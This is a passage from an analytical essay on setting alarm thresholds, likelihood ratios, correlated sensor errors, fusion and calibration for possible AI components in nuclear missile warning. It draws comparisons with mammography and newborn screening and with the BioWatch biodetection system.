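An AUROC of 0.95, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, would be a good result in most fields. But if engineers set such a detector's threshold to allow only 6 false positives in 100 million, it would catch about 0.15% of attacks. Because it would catch so few, only about 1.5% of its rare alarms would be real.

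The AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages the hit rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1, while a missile-warning system can use only the very lowest ones. Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different hit rates in that range.

How much they differ depends on the assumption that the two bell curves have equal widths, which often fails. Two bell curves produce a straight line when both rates are plotted as z values. The line's slope is the width of the benign curve divided by the width of the signal curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected ROC curves from psychology experiments, medical imaging, weather forecasting and other fields. Swets found that straight lines fit the data, but with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5.

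With the same limit on false positives, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 21% of attacks if the slope were 0.5, meaning that attack scores are twice as spread out as benign ones, but only about one in 3 million if the slope were 1.5. A test report that gives only the AUROC is consistent with either result.

Scores may also not follow bell curves, especially in the far tail, where there are few events to check against. Suppose one benign event in a million looks exactly like an attack, as a moonrise did to the new radar in Greenland in 1960. No threshold could separate that event from a real attack, and no score could have a likelihood ratio above about a million. In the running example, an alarm could be at most about 38% likely to be real. Yet these rare lookalikes would lower the AUROC by only about half a millionth.

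### The rule for the best threshold

For any particular score, acting is better than not acting if it does less harm on average:

P(attack | score) × cost of a miss > P(benign | score) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by P(benign | score) and by the cost of a miss shows that the odds of an attack must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. If p is the base rate, the rule is therefore to act when:

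likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. It holds even if the score distributions are not bell curves or differ in width, but it requires the likelihood ratio of the score, which may not rise steadily with the score itself. Landy notes that if signal scores are more spread out than noise scores, a very low score can also be evidence of a signal.

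The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss are both measured by comparing acting with not acting. For a false alarm, it is the harm done by responding to a benign event. For a miss, it is only the harm that a response would have prevented, so deaths that would occur either way do not count. This matters for nuclear retaliation because launching missiles does not stop the warheads already on their way.

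The rule uses the likelihood ratio of a score at the threshold, while the 15 million required in the running example is an average over all alarms, most of which have scores well above the threshold. For the detector with a d′ of 6.6, a score at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 520,000. An event with that score is only about 24% likely to be an attack, even though 90% of all alarms are real. By the rule, this threshold is best for someone who thinks a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring 90% of alarms to be real therefore implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

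A threshold chosen for one use can be wrong for another, as HIV blood tests show. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers set the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Clinics later used the same thresholds to diagnose people. The number infected per 100,000 ranged from about 30 among low-risk donors to about 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of errors were the same in every group, the likelihood ratio at the best threshold would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the methadone clinic visitors. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that people in many practical fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation.

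People may also set their own thresholds if nobody gives them one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for the kind of cracks that form in aircraft wings. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Similarly, two command posts using the Pentagon's planned fusion software could receive an alert with the same confidence score and respond differently.

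According to Swets and colleagues, thresholds in practice usually correspond to likelihood ratios between 1/5 and 5. A threshold in the hundreds of thousands is far outside that range, mainly because the base rate of attacks is so low. The threshold therefore can't be set by values alone. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that in scientific judgements generally, values properly affect how much evidence to require, but only in combination with base rates.

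### A different threshold for each response

An unnecessary check of the data takes a few minutes of an officer's time, while an unnecessary launch could start a nuclear war. The table applies the rule to four responses, using cost ratios guessed for illustration. The last two columns show the share of attacks that would trigger each response if a single detector had to supply all the evidence.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Act if an attack is at least this likely | Likelihood ratio needed | Attacks caught with AUROC 0.95 | Attacks caught with d′ 6.6 |
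|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second look | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1.6 | 83% | 99.9% |
| Send crews to aircraft | 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 15% | 99.4% |
| Wake the president | 1 to 100 | 1% | 16,000 | 0.13% | 96% |
| Launch missiles | 10 to 1 | 91% | 16 million | about 1 in a billion | 78% |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would be useful for choosing which events deserve a second look. It would flag about 140 benign events a year out of the 1,622, though it would miss one attack in six. It would be almost useless for deciding when to wake the president. The better detector would trigger an unnecessary second look about once every year and a half, and would wake the president by mistake about once every 640 years.

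The American system has long used different thresholds for different responses. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines even though their commanders knew the warning data were ambiguous. Marsh explains that the head of the Strategic Air Command could also order the bombers into the air to protect them. The threshold for this could be low because bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, can return to base.

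Official doctrine also sets different standards for warnings with different uses. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Under the instruction, speed comes first when short-range missiles are aimed at troops in a region, and more false reports are acceptable because the troops have little time to take cover. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". According to the instruction, officers can adjust the balance between carrying out a warning task and making false reports, but can never eliminate the chance of a false report.

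Medicine has a similar scheme with two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment. Between the two, the doctor orders a test, and above the higher one, the doctor treats without further testing. In missile warning, the equivalent of ordering a test is to look for more evidence while taking reversible precautions.

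These thresholds are harder to set than the table suggests because a minor response can trigger a more serious one. In June 1980, upgrading a call to a threat assessment conference automatically began preparations for an airborne command post to take off. Soviet officers who saw such preparations could have mistaken them for the beginning of an attack. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm at one stage should therefore include the chance that it leads to something worse.

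The other complication is that the rule compares acting with never acting, while an officer can often wait a minute and decide again. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as the central choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a leader now or wait until the situation is clearer. If a radar will confirm or refute a satellite report in three minutes, an officer who waits for it gives up only the advantage of launching three minutes sooner. This justifies a very high threshold at first for an irreversible response, which can come down only as the chance of further evidence runs out.

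### How bad a missed attack would be

The cost ratio for launching missiles is the most disputed number in the table. Marsh describes the two possible mistakes as failing to retaliate against a real attack and retaliating against an attack that never happened.

People who worry most about missing an attack fear a disarming strike, which destroys the other side's nuclear forces or its ability to command them. Marsh thought submarines near the American coast could hit Washington, NORAD and the bomber bases within minutes. Even if this paralysed the command system only temporarily, it could allow time for a larger attack by land-based missiles. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that American planners have become complacent because they expect a long build-up to war, and recommends training operators for a real surprise. On this view, forces that an enemy can destroy before they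 are used may also fail to deter an attack.

The opposing argument is that a country whose forces can survive an attack does not need to decide in minutes. Scouras emphasises that the American and Soviet arsenals were spread redundantly across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, which made them difficult to strike all at once. If submarines at sea could still retaliate the next day, the United States would lose many of its land-based missiles after a missed warning but could still respond. Launching on a false warning would probably provoke a real attack.

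Much of this disagreement is about what would survive an attack. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies, including launching only after impact and launching while under attack, and concluded that the choice depended partly on how reliable the warning was. The choice also depends on the forces, which governments can change. Russia Matters recommends that the United States encourage Russia to make its forces and command system more survivable, so that Russian leaders have less to fear from an American first strike. They would then need to be surer of an attack before launching made sense, even if Russia's satellites did not improve.

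The remaining disagreement is partly about deterrence. A report from the Hudson Institute describes a tension between preventing deliberate nuclear use and preventing accidents. An enemy who believes the other side will wait for certainty may find a surprise attack more tempting, which would raise the base rate of attacks. If the enemy instead expects a launch on thin evidence, it has reason to fear a mistaken launch and to prepare its own forces to fire quickly. Either way, the threshold can affect the base rate used to calculate it.

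*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe) applies the threshold rule to whether an attack is real, measuring the costs in combat deaths in wars since 1816. It estimates the chance that some state attacks NATO at about 9% a year, but this estimate comes from wars of all kinds, none of them a nuclear exchange. Combat deaths also leave out civilians, who would probably be most of the dead in a nuclear war. The method is sound, but data on past wars cannot determine the cost ratio for this decision.

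Official language can also hide how bad a miss is judged to be compared with a mistaken launch. *Prove It Before You Use It* (War on the Rocks, 2023) describes the president's option to launch under attack when sensors indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". If "medium" meant a 30% chance of an attack, launching would make sense only if missing a real attack were more than twice as bad as launching by mistake. At 70%, it could make sense even if a mistaken launch were twice as bad as a miss.

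The dispute matters less when the detector is weak. Suppose one adviser thinks a missed attack is ten times worse than a mistaken launch, and another thinks a mistaken launch is a hundred times worse than a miss. With a strong detector (d′ of 6.6), the first adviser would set a threshold that catches 93% of attacks, and the second would set one that catches 66%. With a weaker detector (AUROC of 0.95), an average attack gets a score with a likelihood ratio of only about 15. In the running example, an event with that score has a 1 in 108,000 chance of being an attack, so launching on it would make sense only if a miss were more than 100,000 times worse than a mistaken launch. Even if a crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times worse. Both advisers should therefore agree not to launch on the weaker detector's evidence alone.

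### Four jobs for an AI component

An AI component's dangerous error depends on its job, and for some jobs nobody can measure how often that error occurs.

**Raising alarms.** *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a possible system that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. If the system only adds events to a list for officers to check, the dangerous error is a miss, especially if officers stop looking at events not on the list. If its alerts lead directly to preparations for war, false alarms are also dangerous. Engineers can measure its false-positive rate on recorded benign events, though the number of recordings limits the precision. They can measure its hit rate for launches using missile tests, but they can only estimate its hit rate for attacks using simulations. Agahi adds that judging whether a launch is a threat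 requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

**Deleting false tracks.** According to Agahi, in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. The dangerous error for such a filter is to delete the track of a real missile, and a low base rate makes this error easy to underestimate. Suppose the designers decide that deleting a real attack is a million times worse than leaving a false track on the screen. They should then delete a track if the chance of an attack is below one in a million. In the running example, the base rate is already below that, so the filter could delete every track without using any data about the object.

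A better target for the filter is any real missile, whether or not it is part of an attack. Tests and space launches are common enough for engineers to measure how often the filter deletes one, but they cannot be sure the rate would be the same for an unfamiliar missile or one surrounded by decoys. The consequences depend on the size of the attack. A filter that deletes 1% of real tracks would remove about two from an attack of 200 missiles, which would hardly matter, but it would have a 1% chance of hiding an attack by a single missile. If the filter failed to recognise a new type of missile, it could delete all 200.

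**Spotting sensor faults.** Agahi also suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings, so that operators recognise when a warning comes from faulty equipment. Missing a fault would leave a false alarm in place, but blaming a fault for a real attack would be more dangerous. An attack would also produce extremely unusual readings, so software trained on normal ones might classify it as a malfunction. Engineers can measure how many faults the software finds by creating faults deliberately and using maintenance records, though only for the types of fault they think of. They can also measure how often it wrongly reports a fault on an ordinary day, but they have to rely on simulations to estimate how often it would do so during an attack. Software that watched only the sensors would also have missed the failed chip of June 1980.

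**Advising that an alarm is false.** *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that could support restraint by looking for evidence that no attack is under way. It would learn from past false alerts. Sankaran thinks existing computers already help people deal with too little time and too much information in a crisis, but not with the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

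Sankaran's role models are people who doubted their instruments. One was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the satellite alarm of September 1983, who reported it as false despite the system's high stated certainty. Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. This is a likelihood-ratio argument, because a malfunction is more likely than a real attack to produce a detection of five missiles. Another was Leonard Perroots, an American general who did not raise the alert level when Soviet forces raised theirs during the Able Archer exercise that year. An official American review called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

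The main objection is that this algorithm's dangerous error would be to dismiss a real attack, and past alerts cannot show how often it would do so. All of them were false, so an algorithm that called every alert false would score 100% on them. The Petrov and Perroots cases have the same limitation, since there was no attack in either and restraint was bound to be right. An enemy who knew how the algorithm worked could also design an attack to look like a false alarm, perhaps by starting with five missiles.

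The value of the advice depends on the missing error rate. Suppose the algorithm correctly identifies 99% of false alarms but also dismisses 10% of real attacks. When it calls an alarm false, the odds of an attack fall to about a tenth of what they were. When it doesn't, the odds rise ninetyfold, because that happens with 90% of real attacks but only 1% of false alarms. So even though the algorithm was built to encourage restraint, a leader might take its not calling an alarm false as confirmation of an attack.

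Wrong advice to wait is a greater danger in the eyes of people who expect a disarming strike than of those who think forces would survive an attack. Sankaran wants the algorithm to examine an alert from more than a purely technical perspective. If its only information comes from the sensors behind the original warning, it could repeat their mistakes.

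## Second tests: when independent evidence makes up for a weak first alarm

Doctors who screen healthy people for rare diseases also get mostly false alarms, so they test twice. The first test is cheap and misses few cases, but most of its positive results are wrong. Everyone who tests positive then takes a different, more specific test. Together the two tests can be accurate enough for a rare disease even if neither is on its own, as long as whatever causes false positives on the first test rarely causes them on the second.

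### Mammograms and newborn blood tests

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each one. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. In both groups, the radiologists decided which women to recall for further examination, and tissue samples showed which of those women had cancer.

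*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the standard group. Radiologists recalled 2.1% of the women in the AI group, and 30.5% of those recalled had cancer. In the standard group they recalled 1.9%, of whom 25.5% had cancer. So even with the better method, about seven recalls in ten were false.

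*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) adds the cancers that the trial's screening missed. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse by this measure. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the AI group, these figures imply a base rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women and a likelihood ratio of about 55 for a recall.

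The software alone would have done much worse. It gave its top score to 7.2% of mammograms. If the programme had recalled all those women, only 11% of them would have had cancer, even if they had included every case in the group. The radiologists discarded most of the software's warnings. They were not fully independent of it, since the trial showed them the risk scores. But the trial hid the software's marks on suspicious spots until the end of each reading, so the radiologists first searched the image themselves.

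Newborn screening has a lower base rate. German laboratories test a few drops of dried blood from each baby for 17 rare conditions. *A 25-Year Retrospective on Bavaria's Newborn Screening Programme* (Nennstiel, Brockow and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1 baby in 731 has one of them. In 2022 and 2023, 0.40% of first samples in Bavaria tested positive, and 33% of those positives were real, compared with an average of 12% since 1999. The recall rate was 1.76% in 1999, when the programme covered 12 conditions, and has since fallen. One of the drops coincided with better laboratory methods and a second test for a hormone disorder.

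A second test can greatly increase the share of positives that are real. *Harnessing Next-Generation Sequencing as a Timely and Accurate Second-Tier Screening Test* describes a programme that examined the blood chemistry of 22,883 newborns and ran a genetic test on the 421 samples with suspicious results. Doctors then had to recall only seven babies, three of whom had a disease, so the share of positives that were real rose from under 1% to 43%. The other four babies were carriers of a disease, which is the kind of error one would expect from a genetic test.

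Each extra test also adds a way to miss a case. To screen for cystic fibrosis, German laboratories measure one protein, then a second, and then look for 31 mutations. Nennstiel and colleagues know of seven affected children whom this sequence missed. Four had normal levels of the first protein, two had normal levels of the second, and one had mutations that were not among the 31.

### BioWatch: two steps with the same weakness

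The US Department of Homeland Security has run BioWatch since 2003 to detect biological attacks. About 600 collectors in more than 30 American cities draw air through filters, and laboratories test the filters for the DNA of five germs that an attacker might release. The laboratories first run one DNA test for each germ. If a test is positive, they run several more that look for other stretches of the same germ's DNA, and they declare a positive only if these confirm the first result.

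GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) counts 149 such positives from 2003 through 2014, about one a month. None came from an attack, and most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia (rabbit fever). Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to study how common such relatives were in the environment. The second step repeated the first step's mistake because it looked for the same kind of evidence in the same sample.

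The system was quite accurate per filter. If each collector produces one filter a day, 149 positives in twelve years is roughly 6 per 100,000 filters. False alarms were frequent because there were so many filters.

DHS officials argued that these alerts were not false positives because the system had detected something in the air. Odom had noticed the same ambiguity in NORAD's "high confidence" reports. Public health officials had to decide what each alert meant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015), this sometimes took hours of tense discussion, and in 2005 officials in Washington considered closing the National Mall.

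In 2011 and 2012 BioWatch adopted a stricter cut-off, different DNA tests for the first step, and a new second-step test that could tell the harmful bacterium from its harmless relatives. BioWatch had no more positives through 2014. GAO did not investigate whether the changes were responsible, and noted that the yearly numbers had varied widely before without explanation. It also reported that, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, no fix is permanent because new strains keep evolving.

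A stricter cut-off can also make the system miss more attacks, and, as with missile warning, nobody can measure this directly. DHS cannot release live germs over a city, so it tested BioWatch in closed chambers and with harmless substitutes. GAO concluded that DHS had no reliable information about how well the system could detect an attack, and recommended that DHS not upgrade it until it did.

DHS has since turned to algorithms to reduce false alarms. In a planned replacement for BioWatch, officials wanted to pair air-monitoring sensors with an algorithm that flags anomalies. HSToday reports that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals in the same range as a threat. GAO thought it too early to tell whether the algorithm would help, because nobody had used one for this purpose in a city. The department was still offering grants for BioWatch in April 2026. *Why Is It So Hard to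 Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) suggests that BioWatch has survived because nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a flawed system that might one day have detected an attack.

The latest effort is a prize contest for AI that can find both known and unknown threats in DNA from environmental samples. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) describes the aim as moving beyond libraries of known germs. Such AI could catch an engineered germ that BioWatch would miss. But searching for unfamiliar DNA is close to anomaly detection, which had the worst false-positive rates in Axelsson's comparison of intrusion detectors. The environment is also full of unfamiliar organisms that are harmless.

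### Time, harm and feedback

A second test is useful only if its result arrives before people have to act. In Bavaria, 87% of babies with urgent conditions started treatment within 14 days of birth, which left time for repeat tests. BioWatch takes 12 to 36 hours to produce a positive result. Missile warning leaves no time for ordering a second test after the first result, so both sensors must already be running. Even then, the radar's report on a missile from a nearby submarine may leave only a few minutes to act.

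The follow-up should also do little harm. About a quarter of the Bavarian parents reported anxiety and uncertainty after hearing of a positive result. *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism* therefore recommends that laboratories automatically run a second test on the same blood card before they contact the family. The first test it describes detects 99.1% of cases, but only 12.8% of its positive results are true positives.

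Missile warning partly meets this condition. Checking a satellite report against radar data disturbs nobody, but the visible precautions that the military takes while it waits for the result do harm. Commanders could keep the first alarm quiet until they have the radar result, as the laboratories do, but the bombers might then have too little time to escape.

Medical programmes also find out whether they were right. In Google Research's study of AI for mammography, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, researchers monitored recall rates at each site and adjusted the software's threshold to suit. Bavaria's screening centre sends the laboratory details of every missed case it hears of, and the laboratory can then change its cut-offs. Officers could likewise raise a missile-warning threshold if alarms became too frequent, but they would have no missed attacks from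 which to learn that they had raised it too far.

### The arithmetic of independence

In the running example of one attack in 1,000 years, a single detector that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate of about 7 in 100 million for 90% of its alarms to be real. With two sensors, the warning system can require both to sound. The rate at which benign events set off both is:

P(both alarm | benign) = P(first alarms | benign) × P(second alarms | benign and first alarmed)

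The sensors are conditionally independent if a false alarm from the first doesn't make one from the second more likely. The last term is then the second sensor's ordinary false-positive rate. If both sensors have the same rate, it can be as high as the square root of 7 in 100 million, or about 2.6 in 10,000, which is an ordinary engineering target. At 1,622 events a year, each sensor could give one false alarm about every two and a half years.

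Each alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 3,800, its likelihood ratio. The first raises the probability of an attack from 6 in 10 million to about 0.24%, and the second raises it to 90%.

If 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, the second alarm is only 100 times as probable during an attack as after a false first alarm. It therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 instead of 3,800. The pair produces about 38 times too many false alarms, and only 19% of its alarms are real. The table shows other degrees of overlap for the same two sensors, assuming a perfect hit rate.

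| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also trip the second | False alarms compared with the limit | Alarms that are real | One false alarm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026% (independent) | equal | 90% | 9,000 years |
| 0.1% | 4 times | 70% | 2,400 years |
| 1% | 38 times | 19% | 240 years |
| 10% | 380 times | 2% | 24 years |
| 100% | 3,800 times | 0.2% | 2.4 years |

An overlap of 1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 between the two sensors' false alarms. Researchers in most fields would treat such a correlation as zero, and engineers would need a very large number of events to detect it.

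A single event or fault can set off both sensors, and improving each sensor separately does not remove this common cause. If something fooled both sensors once a century, the pair would give at least one false alarm a century, which is 90 times too many in the running example.

Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so when they mistake other things for missiles, their errors are probably independent. But both should detect the real rocket in a missile test or space launch, so their agreement is little evidence that a rocket is part of an attack.

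Faults in the systems that process sensor data are another common cause, since they can put a whole attack on the screens when no sensor has detected anything. A failed chip did this in June 1980. Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, only the one about the Mount Hebo radar began with the kind of error that a second sensor is good at catching.

An enemy or saboteur could also cause false alarms from both sensors at once by attacking software that handles data from both. Records of accidental false alarms cannot show how likely that is.

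### Errors that AI models share

Two AI models can make the same errors, so their opinions may not be independent. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small language models made by Meta, Alibaba and Google to accept or reject factual claims without looking anything up. The researchers had made some of the claims false by changing a number or a name. When a number had been changed, all three models accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and when a name had been changed, 18 times as often.

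The correlation between the models' errors was similar in both cases, at about 0.40 and 0.37. The multiples probably differ because the models individually missed fewer of the changed names. A given correlation multiplies joint errors more when individual errors are rarer. For two missile sensors with false-positive rates of 2.6 in 10,000, a correlation of 0.4 would produce about 1,500 times as many joint false alarms as if their errors were independent.

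These models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, and accepting a false sentence is a different error from mistaking a fire for a missile. But the experiment shows that models from three companies can share many of their mistakes. Zhou and Lin also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, which found that a large panel of language models can amount to far fewer independent votes than it has members. Sending a case to a person when the models disagree is a common safeguard, but it cannot catch an error that all the models share.

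When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for each claim, the unanimous errors disappeared. This was a best case because the references were known to be correct and relevant, but the result suggests that new evidence is more useful than another model's assessment of the old evidence. In missile warning, a second AI model that reads the same satellite images is a poor substitute for a radar. Even a radar model might share errors with the satellite model if both were trained on the same simulated attacks.

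Calibrating each sensor's model separately isn't enough to determine the probability of attack when both alarms sound. Suppose that each model correctly gives a 0.24% chance of attack when its own sensor's alarm sounds. If both sound, the correct probability is 90% if their errors are independent, 19% if 1% of the first sensor's false alarms trip the second, and still 0.24% if the second sensor always repeats the first. Both models give 0.24% in all three cases, so software that averaged their outputs would always report 0.24%, while software that assumed independence would always report 90%.

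Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues that if models with overlapping information each optimise their own accuracy, the average of their probabilities will be too low. In a simulation of five models with a base rate of 30%, the combined system missed about seven times as many events as when each model reported its own belief. For missile warning, this would mean missed attacks rather than false alarms.

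Wang's proof covers only two models and depends on the doubtful assumption that the true probability of the event is the average of their beliefs. If both models are already calibrated, that average can be the true probability only when they agree. Wang also found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the outputs of models trained on records of network intrusions and card fraud. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because the outputs of good models should rise and fall together as they respond to the same attacks. Finding shared errors requires comparing the outputs separately for benign events and for attacks.

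### Fusing the two sensors

The Pentagon's planned fusion software raises this problem in a new form because it would combine infrared, radar and intelligence data into a single score. A flaw in one model or its training data could then distort the evidence from both sensors at once. The sensors would still respond to different physics, but a false-positive rate of 2.6 in 10,000 for each part would no longer be enough. The fused alert as a whole would need a rate of about 7 in 100 million.

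A fused score can also be high when only one sensor has detected anything, if that signal is strong enough. If both sensors responded to every attack in the training simulations, the model might learn to rely mostly on whichever signal was easier to read, while still appearing to use both.

The statistical case for fusion is still strong, because the two-sensor rule discards information by reducing each sensor's report to a yes or a no. A faint infrared signal and a faint radar track that match in place and time may be better evidence than two strong signals that don't match.

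Suppose two sensors have independent errors, scores that follow bell curves of equal width, and a d′ of 5.1 each. If an alarm requires each score to pass its own threshold, the pair can catch 90% of attacks in the running example while 90% of alarms are real. Adding the two scores instead gives a combined d′ of √(5.1² + 5.1²), or about 7.2. At the same false-positive rate, this catches 97% of attacks and misses about a quarter as many.

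Fusion can also correct for some common causes. If the records show that solar storms, for instance, disturb both sensors, a model can learn to give the sensors' agreement less weight during storms, which a fixed rule that counts two detections cannot do. But the model can learn this only for causes that have occurred often enough to appear in the records, and the required error rates are so low that the dangerous causes may never have occurred.

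Detectors of AI-generated images offer some practical evidence. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system that combined five scores from three detectors. On 2,000 pictures of faces, it did no better than its best single member, with an AUROC of 0.990 against that member's 0.996. After the researchers refitted the combining model on the same kind of pictures, it beat that member by a small but clear margin. Fusion therefore helped when the system had learned how the detectors behaved on the kind of data it was judging, and no such data exist for a nuclear attack.

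The system handled missing information worse. When four of the five scores were absent and the remaining one indicated a real photograph, it gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Its training had included no cases with missing scores. The failures also weren't independent. Three of the scores came from versions of one detector that prepared images in the same way, and all three failed together. In missile warning, sensors are most likely to go silent when they are faulty or under attack, so how a fused model handles a missing sensor matters a great deal.

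Singh and colleagues remedied both failures simply by giving no verdict unless at least two detectors of different design had produced a score. The two-sensor rule is stricter because it requires the sensors to agree as well as to be working. A warning system could combine the two approaches by using the fused score to decide what officers look at first, and still requiring separate detections by satellite and radar, processed by separate software, before any serious response. It would miss some of the extra attacks that fusion catches. Each alert would also have to show which sensors contributed to its score, so officers could tell whether two sensors agreed or one had produced a very strong signal.

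## Calibration: what it promises and why the usual measures miss rare events

The arithmetic for two sensors assumed that each model's 0.24% was accurate. That is justified only if the models are calibrated, meaning that a share p of all the events to which a model gives probability p turn out to be attacks. This has to hold for every probability the model uses, so a model whose 0.24% estimates are accurate can still be miscalibrated at 90%.

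Calibration describes groups of events, not single ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

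Imagine 100 events, 10 of them attacks, and two detectors that raise the alarm when they assign an event more than a 50% probability of being an attack. Detector A assigns every event 10%. Detector B assigns every attack 45% and every benign event 40%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.415 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.174 |

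Neither detector ever raises the alarm, so both are right about the 90 benign events and wrong about the 10 attacks. Detector A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell attacks from benign events. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), always giving the base rate is the only way to be calibrated with no discrimination. Detector B separates attacks from benign events perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong, since every event it rates at 45% is an attack and every event it rates at 40% is benign.

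Detector B is still better, because anyone with a record of past cases could make it perfect by relabelling 45% as 100% and 40% as 0%. No relabelling would help detector A. Zhu and Ebert likewise write that statistical correction can always fix a weather forecast's calibration but cannot make the forecast better at separating cases. The difficulty for missile warning is that relabelling requires a record that includes attacks.

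### The two usual measures

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort events into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average stated probability with the share of its events that were attacks:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of events in the bin) × |average stated probability − share that were attacks|

For detector B this is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.415 if 40% and 45% fall in separate bins. If the bins are ten points wide, both fall in the same one and the error drops to 0.305, although the detector is unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. They also found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent families of language models.

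The Brier score needs no bins. It counts an attack as 1 and a benign event as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Unlike the expected calibration error, it is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best long-run average score by giving the true probabilities. But it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and in the example the useless detector A gets a better score than detector B.

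The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the two apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation that requires calculating the Brier score three times. The first is for the forecasts as issued. The second is for recalibrated forecasts, in which the observed frequency replaces each stated probability. The third is for a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Then:

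Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = issued score − recalibrated score
- resolution = base-rate score − recalibrated score
- uncertainty = base-rate score = base rate × (1 − base rate)

Resolution measures how far the observed frequency of attacks in each group lies from the base rate, so it is zero when every group contains the same share of attacks. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Detector A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is just the uncertainty, 0.09. Detector B has a calibration error of 0.174 and a resolution of 0.09, the highest possible value.

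### How averages hide the rare cases

In the running example, one event in 1,622,000 is an attack. Suppose a detector assigns every event a 1% chance of being one. Its expected calibration error is about 0.01 and its Brier score about 0.0001, and both would look excellent in a test report. But the detector overstates the probability of an attack by a factor of about 16,000, and its probabilities add up to about 16 nuclear attacks a year.

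The numbers look good because both measures use absolute differences, and 1% differs from almost zero by only one percentage point. A simple comparison would show how poorly the detector performs. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the usual benchmark that a useful forecast should have a lower Brier score than its uncertainty term. Here that term is about 0.0000006, so the 1% detector's Brier score is about 160 times worse than that of someone who always gives the base rate.

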